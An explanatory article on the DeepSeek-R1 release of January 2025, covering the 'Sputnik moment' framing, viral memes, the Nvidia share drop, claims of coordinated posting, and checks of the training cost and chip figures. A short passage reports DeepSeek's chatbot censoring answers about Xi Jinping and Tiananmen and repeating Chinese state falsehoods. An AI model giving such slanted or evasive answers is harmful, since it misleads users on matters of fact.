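# The "DeepSeek moment" memes and the framing of DeepSeek-R1 as AI's Sputnik moment

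## What happened in January 2025, and why was it called a Sputnik moment?

The "DeepSeek moment" refers to the shock of late January 2025, after the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek gave away DeepSeek-R1, an AI model that seemed to match the best American ones. A week after the release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before. Memes about the model spread across social media within days, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Commentators have since used "DeepSeek moment" more loosely for any cheap Chinese technical advance that surprises the West.

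A "Sputnik moment" is an event that convinces a country it has fallen behind a rival and must mobilise. Calling R1 a Sputnik moment is therefore a claim about the United States and China as well as about the software.

### DeepSeek and its two models

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer owned the company and paid for its research. News reports in January 2025 often conflated two of its models.

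The earlier one is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek (2024) announced on 26 December 2024. V3 is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million. That figure drew little notice outside the field until a month later.

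Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export controls, which since October 2022 have limited the advanced AI chips that companies may sell to China. The first version of the rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with very fast links to other chips. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's leading H100 chip with slower links, so Chinese firms could buy it legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek therefore trained V3 on hardware that the US government had meant to be weaker than the best available.

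DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on V3. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which helps most on problems where a first guess often fails, such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the best-known example at the time.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the researchers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by having it attempt each training question 16 times. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known solution, and for code, it ran the model's program against a set of tests. The researchers did not grade the steps in between. The training procedure then took each attempt's reward, subtracted the average for its group of attempts and divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts that scored above average became more likely in future, and those below average became less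 likely.

During this training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. To produce R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training.

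DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025, claiming performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". It put the model under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and explicitly allowed others to train new models on R1's outputs. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone with enough hardware can download the trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek and most of the press used the term "open source" slightly loosely, since the company did not release its training data. People without such hardware could pay to use R1 on DeepSeek's servers, at $2.19 per million output tokens, which is very roughly 750,000 English words.

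### From the release to the crash

R1 came out on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The next day, Tuesday 21 January, Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture of private companies that he said would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. AI-related shares rallied on Wednesday. For a few days, the largest AI spending plan yet announced was in the news alongside a Chinese model that had reportedly cost less than $6 million to train, and much of the later commentary and many of the jokes drew on that contrast.

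Andreessen first posted about R1 on Friday 24 January. He had made his name with the Netscape web browser, ran one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms and supported Trump. On X he called R1 "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen" and, because it was open source, "a profound gift to the world", as quoted in NE Herald's *DeepSeek Chinese AI chatbot pushes American stock market into chaos*. The post did not present R1 as part of a rivalry, since a gift to the world would benefit Americans too.

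On Sunday 26 January, Andreessen posted again: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The model had not changed since his post two days earlier. The word "Sputnik" evoked a rivalry between two powers, although this post, like the first, did not mention China or the United States. Others soon made the comparison explicit. On Monday morning, Hetzner (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, that R1 suggested China had caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it.

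Meanwhile the public had found DeepSeek's free phone app. Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that the app ran on V3 and had been available in the US since 10 January, ten days before R1's release. More than 80% of its downloads came in the week up to 27 January. It passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January, up from 31st a couple of days earlier, according to Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play*, or on Monday, according to Dawn. On Google's store it had reached only 14th.

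On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, reporting for Reuters, put the loss in market value at $592.7 billion. Bloomberg's figure, carried by The Edge Singapore, was $589 billion; the gap probably comes from different counts of Nvidia's shares. Either figure was a record one-day loss at the time for any company on Wall Street, and more than double the previous record of about $279 billion, which Nvidia had lost in September 2024. The $1 trillion figure in NE Herald's story refers to a whole index of technology shares, not to Nvidia alone.

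The Nasdaq composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 612.47 points, or 3.1%, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). Most of the losses were in companies that supply the AI industry. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, the longer version of the Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reports that the chipmakers Marvell and Broadcom lost 19.1% and 17.4%, and that the main index of semiconductor shares had its worst day since March 2020. Power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell. Microsoft, which buys chips rather than selling them, lost only 2.1%. The day was fairly ordinary elsewhere in the market. The broad S&P 500 index fell 1.5%, the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7%, and even the Nasdaq closed slightly above where it had started the year.

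DeepSeek had already published the cost figure a month before the crash and R1 a week before it. Technology shares slipped on Friday 24 January, but far less than they fell on Monday. The main change over the weekend was that more people were paying attention, through the app, Andreessen's post and the first wave of jokes. Some of this talk came before the crash, so not all of it was a reaction to the fall in shares. That doesn't prove the talk moved the market, since investors also need time to digest a technical paper.

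### The satellite and the American response

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the world's first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds (83 kilograms), much more than anything the United States had in development, according to the U.S. State Department's *Sputnik, 1957*. Radio and television stations around the world rebroadcast its signal. The satellite itself was harmless, but many people concluded that a country with rockets able to launch satellites would soon have missiles able to reach the United States, according to a National Park Service history. Americans also learned that the Soviet Union had tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile that year.

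Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, argued in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* that Americans' doubts about their own technology did not fully develop until two months after Sputnik's launch. By then the Soviets had put a dog into orbit, and the first American attempt to launch a satellite, Vanguard, had exploded on the launch pad in December. The United States launched its first satellite, Explorer, on 31 January 1958.

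Americans also disagreed about what Sputnik meant. *Sputnik Moments*, by the historian Wang (2015), describes two camps among scientists. Edward Teller, an influential nuclear physicist, called it a defeat "worse than Pearl Harbor" and wanted a vast expansion of nuclear weapons. More moderate scientists thought the launch had not changed the military balance but should be taken as a warning about American science and education. President Dwight Eisenhower sided broadly with the moderates. About a month after the launch, he said on television and radio that the West was still well ahead in overall military strength, and he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to a new post as his science adviser.

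In 1958, Eisenhower approved the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) within the Department of Defense. It took over missile defence and other projects that the armed services were fighting over, and later funded the early research behind the internet. Eisenhower at first wanted the space programme inside the Pentagon too, but Killian and his colleagues persuaded him that this would militarise space research and hinder international cooperation. The government instead turned an existing aeronautics committee into a civilian agency, NASA, which began work that October.

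Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958 (Physics Today, *The impact of Sputnik on education*, 2007). It paid for better teaching of mathematics, science and foreign languages, and created the first federal student loans (Annenberg Classroom, *National Defense Education Act Targets Math, Science, Foreign Language*). The word "Defense" was a tactic to win support in Congress for school funding that some people already wanted. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested after the launch that an education bill would have a better chance as a defence measure, and its sponsors renamed it.

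Federal support for research and development rose steeply for about a decade. Wang notes that much more of the increase went to applied work, especially for defence and space, than to basic science. Politicians also exploited the fear in the 1960 presidential campaign with talk of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, and John F. Kennedy beat Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon.

### Earlier Sputnik moments

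The phrase was already well worn by 2025. Barack Obama had used it fourteen years before Andreessen's post, in his State of the Union address on 25 January 2011. "This is our generation's Sputnik moment," he told Congress, and he asked for investment in biomedical research, information technology and especially clean energy. He had in mind a recession at home and the economic rise of China and India, rather than a launch or any other single event. He had already compared the country's energy problem to Sputnik in a campaign speech in 2008. By Wang's count, Lyndon Johnson was the only president after Eisenhower who mentioned Sputnik more often than Obama. Obama used the comparison to argue for public spending, much as the sponsors of the education bill had.

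The phrase had already been applied to AI, with China as the country in shock. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who once ran Google's business in China, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China's Sputnik moment was the success of AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo played Go, a board game that originated in China more than two thousand years ago. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in 2017. Two months after the second match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The idea was familiar enough that the media scholar Meng (2023) titled a study of Chinese AI policy *This is China’s Sputnik moment*. In Kai-Fu Lee's account, a Western program had shown China that it was behind. Andreessen reversed the roles, comparing a Chinese program to Sputnik,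 with the United States as the country in shock.

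## What did the memes say, and who was posting them?

Many of the jokes shared that week mocked American technology companies, above all Meta and OpenAI. Fewer dealt with the contest between countries that "Sputnik" evokes. The fullest record is *DeepSeek* (2025), an entry on the meme catalogue website Know Your Meme. The entry records who posted the memes, when, and how many likes they got. Its editors picked posts that were already popular, so it shows what spread but isn't a fair sample of what people posted.

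### Jokes about cheap work and rich companies

Specialists and hobbyists reacted first. On the day of the release, someone posted about R1 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers, and the post drew about 1,000 upvotes and 360 comments in five days. A day after the release, Niels Rogge, a machine learning engineer, wrote on X that DeepSeek "basically does what OpenAI initially intended to do", since it had published both the model and an account of how it was made. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reprinted his post in a collection of reactions.

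The "side project" joke began on 22 January, when the X user hxiao explained that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, already owned many GPUs (chips used to train AI) for trading, and that DeepSeek was "their side project for squeezing those gpus". The post had 373,000 views and 4,100 likes within five days. On 25 January another user, Jack Forge, posted the best-known picture version. It shows a man at a whiteboard covered with the names of "new" social media companies, with the caption "It's a side project. I call it DeepSeek."

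The "side project" description had some basis, since High-Flyer owned and funded DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was a separate company with about 2,000 specialised AI chips, and the phrase made it sound much more casual than it was.

On 23 January Aarush Sah posted the meme aimed at Meta, the owner of Facebook. It uses a scene from the 2008 film *Iron Man* in which the villain shouts at his engineers because they can't reproduce, in a proper laboratory, a device the hero built from scraps in a cave. The Daily Dot's *27 absolutely brutal memes about China’s DeepSeek winning at A.I* describes Sah's version as having the face of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the villain and Meta's logo on the scientist. DeepSeek was the hero, and the joke was that Meta had fallen behind despite having far more money and better chips.

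Sah's picture gathered over 10,000 likes in two days. On the same day, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, posted that R1 matched o1's reasoning at one twenty-fifth of the price. That post got about 1,500 likes over the same two days. The comparison is rough because the accounts had different followings, but the joke about cheapness seems to have spread much further than the price comparison.

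An anonymous post that day on Blind, a forum for verified employees of technology companies, appeared to confirm the joke. The writer claimed that Meta's generative AI group was in "panic mode" and that engineers were "moving frantically to dissect DeepSeek". News stories and meme collections repeated the claim widely. The post remains one unnamed person's account, and verified employment does not show that it is true.

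OpenAI was the other favourite target. One widely shared picture showed DeepSeek's supposed technology chief looking at OpenAI's $500 billion, the sum announced for Stargate, and offering to clone the company in two weeks for $5 million. Another meme read, "Unlike OpenAI, Deepseek is open AI." On 27 January a user called Daniel asked for help for "my favorite Bay Area nonprofit", which he said was under Chinese attack. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit but was by then worth a great deal of money. Another user couldn't believe that "ChatGPT lost its job to AI". Others joked that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just lost his chance at "generational" wealth.

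In other jokes, DeepSeek stole from OpenAI. In one, OpenAI's engineers recognise their ex-girlfriends on the staff page of DeepSeek's website. These jokes were circulating by Monday 27 January, a day before OpenAI publicly warned about Chinese companies copying its models through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. People shared them alongside the jokes about the cave, though they fit poorly with those jokes, because DeepSeek's low costs would be less embarrassing to American engineers if it had copied OpenAI.

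After shares fell on Monday, the subject of the memes changed again, this time to the market. In one imagined conversation, a trader learns that China has sunk the market, asks whether it has invaded Taiwan, and is told that "they made a slightly faster chatbot". The financial account Geiger Capital compared DeepSeek with Covid-19, as a surprise from a Chinese laboratory that took down US markets. The writer Trung Phan joked that the memes themselves had caused the selling, with a picture of semiconductor fund managers "after seeing 4 memes about DeepSeek on X", which appeared in a selection by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

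### The bottle-cap meme

The most-liked post in Know Your Meme's entry mocked the European Union rather than Meta or OpenAI. On Sunday 26 January, the day of his Sputnik post, Andreessen shared a picture of AI companies fighting one another while the EU was busy with bottle caps. An EU rule that took effect in the summer of 2024 requires the caps of plastic drinks bottles to stay attached after opening. The post got over 74,000 likes in a day. A Reddit user then shared it on r/PeterExplainsTheJoke, a forum where people ask for jokes to be explained, and it received 7,000 upvotes there.

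Andreessen's post used an existing format. Three days earlier, an X user called vittorio had posted "AI race, summarized", in which sea monsters representing China and the US fight while Europe, drawn as a cartoon, tries to push a square block through a round hole. Another version showed a three-headed dragon, with American and Chinese apps for two heads and a bottle with its cap attached for the third. Of all the memes, these came closest to the race framing. Their jokes relied on the assumptions that there was a race, that it had two serious entrants and that making rules was a way of losing. Andreessen had a far larger audience than most of the people posting jokes, so his 74,000 likes partly reflect his fame.

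The reach of the bottle-cap meme is better documented than that of any other. *Situation report* (2025), from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, covers social media posts about China and AI from December 2024 to May 2025. Variations of the meme were among the most widely shared of its 1,277 Czech posts. Filip Turek, a Czech member of the European Parliament who opposes closer European integration, shared it, as did the conservative senator Zdeněk Hraba. One Czech user wrote that Elon Musk had caught a rocket in mid-air, the Chinese had built DeepSeek, and Europe had made a bottle cap that would save "0.00257 sea lions per bottle". Czechs were using DeepSeek to make a point in an argument they were already having about the EU.

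The format was still in use later that year. *Anatomy of a Meme* (Paolanti, 2025) describes a version in which China and the United States brawl in a bar while the EU sits nearby, reading with headphones on. Paolanti, a constitutional lawyer, thought the picture contained some truth but left out European firms such as Mistral, and argued that the EU was pursuing a slower strategy of setting rules that others might adopt.

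### Recordings of the model censoring itself

Some of the most popular posts were partly or entirely serious. On 24 January the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong posted a recording of DeepSeek's chatbot censoring its own answer in real time once Xi Jinping came up. The post received over 16,000 likes in three days. The next day a Reddit user, panamasian_14, posted a similar recording about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed student-led protests in 1989. It got 9,800 upvotes and 700 comments in two days.

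Testers soon confirmed the behaviour. A New York Times story, carried by Deccan Herald as *DeepSeek’s answers include Chinese propaganda, researchers say*, reported that the chatbot declined sensitive questions about Xi and avoided or deflected others about Tiananmen and Taiwan. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, questioned it about a sample of false stories about China, Russia and Iran. Its answers matched Beijing's official views 80% of the time, and a third of them included explicit falsehoods spread by Chinese officials. NewsGuard chose stories likely to draw such answers, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

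DeepSeek's censorship also became a meme, including among people who were tired of hearing about it. In one cartoon, an outsider urges a group to ask DeepSeek about Tiananmen. Someone gives him a thumbs-up, and the group goes back to watching the stock market crash.

### The two camps

Know Your Meme's *Why Is The Tech Industry Freaking Out About 'DeepSeek'?*, published as shares were falling, divided tech users on X into two teams. One believed that "Silicon Valley is a bubble waiting to pop", and the other that "Chinese tech is sus" (suspicious). The second team suspected an operation funded by the Chinese Communist Party to damage American companies.

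People in the first camp were pleased for various reasons. Some couldn't afford OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions. Some worked in technology and thought American firms had inflated the cost of running these models, or preferred models that anyone could download. A few had political reasons, like the user ProudSocialist, who wrote that China had "outplayed U.S. billionaires".

Neal Khosla, a technology entrepreneur, wrote the best-known post from the suspicious camp on 24 January. He called the release a "psyop" (psychological operation) and "economic warfare" meant to make "American ai unprofitable". His father, Vinod Khosla, is an investor in OpenAI (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*).

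Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, made a narrower claim, telling CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January that DeepSeek's model was "roughly on par with the best American models", according to Newsio (2025). But he doubted that the company had been frank about its hardware. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2025), adding that it couldn't talk about them because American export controls barred their sale to China. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the remark, and another copy of the clip got over 5 million views in three days.

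Wang gave no source for the number, and the next section examines whether it was right. His claim differs from Khosla's, since a company can hide its chips without taking part in a plot against American industry, but people on social media tended to combine the two claims.

Several of those who voiced suspicion had money at stake. Scale AI supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Josh Kushner, another OpenAI investor, attacked "pro-America technologists" for praising what he said was Chinese AI built with misappropriated American technology (Jammot, 2025, *With China's DeepSeek, US tech fears red threat*, AFP). Palmer Luckey, a technology entrepreneur who supported Trump, suggested that people were amplifying DeepSeek's success to undermine the president. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and it didn't determine everyone's view. Andreessen had called R1 a gift to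 the world, even though his firm had invested heavily in American AI.

Some of the people involved did not fit neatly into either camp. Andreessen admired the model and also treated it as a warning. The X account kimmonismus, which spread the clip of Wang, posted two days later: "Keep those memes coming. Maybe we get more for free." Zhiding Yu, an Nvidia researcher whose team had lost a Chinese intern to DeepSeek in 2023, warned that stirring up hostility to Chinese researchers would be self-defeating and further reduce competitiveness.

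GovCIO Media's opinion piece *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon* calls DeepSeek "an event in information warfare" and urges American intelligence agencies to treat stories about AI as national security threats, but it concedes that there was no direct evidence of a deliberate attack.

### Were the posts genuine?

From 25 January, users of several Reddit forums accused DeepSeek or the Chinese government of astroturfing (coordinating posts to look like spontaneous enthusiasm). On 26 January a user posted a picture on r/ChatGPT with the sarcastic caption "Isn't DeepSeek Amazing". It drew over 1,700 upvotes and 500 comments in three days, many of which alleged a pro-China campaign. Similar threads appeared on r/singularity, r/ClaudeAI and r/fucktheccp. On 28 January another user posted a meme complaining about the flood of positive DeepSeek memes, and commenters blamed Chinese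 bots until moderators locked the thread.

These users had noticed a sudden rush of similar, favourable posts. A paid campaign would produce that, but so would public interest in a free app that had just reached the top of Apple's chart.

Two companies that sell analysis of online manipulation examined actual accounts. New York-based Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media had promoted the launch and the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance in AI. Paul and Nellis (2025) reported this for Reuters on 30 January in *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*. The fuller text in Business Recorder lists the platforms as X, Facebook, Instagram and the Chinese services Toutiao and Weibo. Most of this was official accounts openly promoting a national success, which is not astroturfing. The only hint of covert activity was a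 video on a YouTube channel that behaved like those in Shadow Play, a coordinated pro-China campaign of at least 30 channels that Australian researchers identified in 2023.

The Reuters story doesn't say how many people the state-linked posts reached, and it doesn't mention Reddit or the memes. The posts did come "ahead of" the fall in shares, as the headline puts it, but they may not have affected it. CEIAS's counts for Central Europe show that official Chinese accounts mostly got little attention there. A Hungarian-language Facebook page linked to Chinese state radio published 47 posts about China and AI in six months and got 325 interactions in total, while the most popular channels got more than 20,000. In Czechia, however, a state radio video featuring DeepSeek passed two million views.

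Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, made a much stronger claim in *DeepSeek hype fueled by fake profiles*. It examined 41,864 profiles that discussed DeepSeek between 21 January and 4 February and judged 3,388 of them, about 8%, to be fake. On X the share was 15%, which Cyabra said was double the usual rate. The flagged profiles reused one another's pictures, posted at the same moments and copied the same praise word for word, which are reasonable signs of coordination.

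The case that Beijing was responsible is weaker. It rests on a resemblance to earlier Chinese networks, and Cyabra also found fake accounts using the DeepSeek hashtag to sell crypto tokens or promote a competitor. Cyabra thought it telling that 44.7% of the fake profiles were created in 2024, "aligning" with DeepSeek's launch, but DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and R1 was released in 2025. Cyabra also gives 2,158 as the total number of posts by fake profiles on X in one place, and as their posts on 3 February alone in another. The fake activity peaked on 3 February, a week after the crash and well after the main memes had spread, so these accounts seem more likely to have joined the craze than to have started it.

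Covert Chinese campaigns about American AI do exist. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a later one, in which operators probably working from China used ChatGPT to write posts in the voices of ordinary Americans complaining that data centres raised their electricity bills. OpenAI banned the accounts and could read the operators' instructions and work reports. Nobody has published comparably strong evidence about the DeepSeek memes.

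### What ordinary users posted

Researchers have counted who posted about DeepSeek and tried to score the mood of their posts. No published study appears to have measured whether the memes changed anyone's opinion of AI, China or a race between China and the United States.

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, searched posts from January and February 2025 by seventeen groups of users on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, for "deepseek" or "deep seek". Posts about DeepSeek rose slightly after 20 January among AI researchers, computer scientists, engineers and people with a general interest in AI. Other groups posted almost nothing about it until 27 January, when the app and the share prices were in the news. In nearly every group with enough data, posting peaked a day or two later. About 21% of the people with a general interest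 in AI posted about DeepSeek at least once, compared with 5% of economists and 0.4% of marine biologists.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the news from that of seeing other people post. They used an epidemic model in which R₀ = (β/γ) × λ, where β is the rate at which one active account draws in a follower, γ is the rate at which people stop posting on the subject, and λ measures how densely the members of a group follow one another. If R₀ is above 1, discussion can at first grow within the group without further news. Activists for and against AI reacted to the news almost identically. On 27 January, people in both groups who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek began posting about it at about 110 times the normal rate. But R₀ at the peak was 1.8 among the supporters and only 1.1 among the opponents, whose interest faded sooner.

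The model can't fully distinguish one person imitating another from two like-minded people reading the same headline an hour apart, so some of this "spread" may be shared interest. It also doesn't separate news links from jokes. Still, specialists posted first and everyone else followed after the headlines, as one would expect without a campaign.

*Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026), the largest English-language study of users' mood, covers 7,400 posts and 39,249 comments on Reddit's r/deepseek from January to May 2025. It used VADER, a program that scores each text from −1 to +1 by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative terms. VADER rated 47% of posts positive, 24% negative and 28% neutral, with similar results for comments. Discussions comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT were 91% positive.

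These numbers are weak evidence of public opinion. People who join a forum devoted to a product tend to like it, and many came for help installing the model or logging in. The researchers found that their word-list program often marked memes and sarcastic remarks as negative, so it was least reliable on the material that matters here. They also found that people arguing about censorship seldom joined the technical discussions, and vice versa, which suggests that the forum had several separate audiences. R&D World reported that a smaller sample from X was 39% positive, 47% neutral and 14% negative.

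Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, China's nearest equivalent to X, from August 2023 to January 2025. Official and corporate accounts mostly promoted compliance with the rules. Ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about plagiarism, misinformation and who counts as the author of a text. Posts that raised questions of justice or survival got up to 7.3 times as much engagement as those in line with policy. The study period ends just as R1 appears, so the study describes DeepSeek's audience in China better than that audience's reaction to R1.

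In *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) classified 59,679 Weibo posts as 46% positive, 40% neutral and 14% negative, according to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. They used a language model that agreed with human labels 82% of the time. Weibo removes some political criticism, so the actual reaction was probably less positive than these figures suggest. Posting peaked on 27 January, the Monday of the crash in New York. The main themes included technological self-reliance and rivalry with the United States, whereas Chinese discussion of ChatGPT had centred on schoolwork, writing and privacy.

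## Were the memes right about cheap training and export controls?

The price in the jokes was close to the one DeepSeek had published, but most of the jokes compared it with the wrong thing.

### The $6 million figure

The $5.576 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and covers only V3. Training on each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 H800 hours (an H800 hour is one chip running for one hour), so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours. Two more short stages, which let V3 handle longer documents and improved its answers, brought the total to 2.788 million hours. DeepSeek's engineers assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

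This figure is a final-run cost, meaning the price of the computing used in the last training run alone. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so no one was billed this amount. The report explicitly excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments" (ablation experiments remove part of a design to see whether it matters). The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips.

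DeepSeek did not publish the cost of training R1 itself until September 2025, when *Nature* published Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the breakdown shown in the table below, which totals 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000. In January, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million, based on the number and length of the answers the model wrote during training.

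| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

People who said that R1 cost $6 million were citing V3's cost, but the mistake hardly mattered. R1 is V3 plus some cheap extra training, and the two together cost $5.87 million.

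Many people suspected that the figure was false. Epoch AI checked it against the size of the model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that work in the hours DeepSeek reported, its chips would have had to run at a modest 23% or so of their maximum speed, and Epoch AI thought the hours were "if anything high". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs and estimates 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Neither check could confirm how much text DeepSeek used, but both suggest that the figure is plausible.

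The comparisons in the memes were much worse. The picture that set $5 million against OpenAI's $500 billion compared one training run with a multi-year plan to build data centres. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best American models, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. By his figure, V3 was several times cheaper to train than Sonnet, while the picture implied a factor of a hundred thousand.

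Amodei also argued that a saving of this size was normal. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled were trained, and he judged it about a factor of two behind them, so a model costing an eighth as much would have fit the trend. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders cannot check his calculation. But he conceded that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations", and that no Chinese company had previously been the first to show the expected fall in cost.

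The joke about Meta holds up best. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million GPU hours on the better H100 chip and performed no better than V3. Llama's final training run took eleven times as many hours as V3's.

In 2026, after two Chinese AI companies listed their shares and had to disclose their spending, it became clearer how much of the cost of developing a model falls outside the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 12.3% of research computing costs at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%, about $500 million out of $5 billion. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its $5.87 million would imply roughly $26 million to $61 million of research computing. This range is a rough guide,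 since DeepSeek was also developing other models, but it is more useful than the figure in the memes.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The best-known outside estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800. It estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s, an older chip, in 2021, before any export restrictions. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek, with that much hardware, was by no means a "side project".

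Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s matches this total, but Patel and colleagues say explicitly that the 50,000 Hoppers were not all H100s. They believed DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and that the rest were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. Amodei had repeated the H100 claim in interviews, and corrected himself in a footnote to his essay.

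The estimate has its own weaknesses. SemiAnalysis based it on its own tracking of chip supply and often qualified its claims with "we believe". Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having 10,000 banned H100s. DeepSeek has not published an inventory of its chips. SemiAnalysis also suggested that DeepSeek had left R1's computing costs out of the original paper because they would reveal a larger fleet. DeepSeek later reported that R1's training ran on only 512 chips, which is evidence against that explanation.

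Owning a large fleet of chips does not contradict the $5.6 million figure. At Amodei's rough price of $1 billion for 50,000 chips, buying the 2,048 used to train V3 would have cost about $41 million, and a company needs many more for experiments and serving users.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Distillation could make a model look cheaper than it was, because the owner of the copied model has already paid for the research that made its answers good. DeepSeek showed how well distillation works using its own models. It trained small existing models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an intermediate version of R1, and this turned them into reasoning models. Epoch AI judged the cost of training on that many examples negligible.

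But distillation would not have reduced the hours in the table by much. About 96% of V3's hours went into the main training on text, which DeepSeek would have needed anyway. Distillation might instead explain why V3 and R1 were so good for the money.

OpenAI said in late January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" but presented none. OpenAI made more detailed accusations on 12 February 2026 in a memo to a committee of Congress. It alleged that DeepSeek had taken its intellectual property and was still doing so, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs,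 according to the legal journal Just Security.

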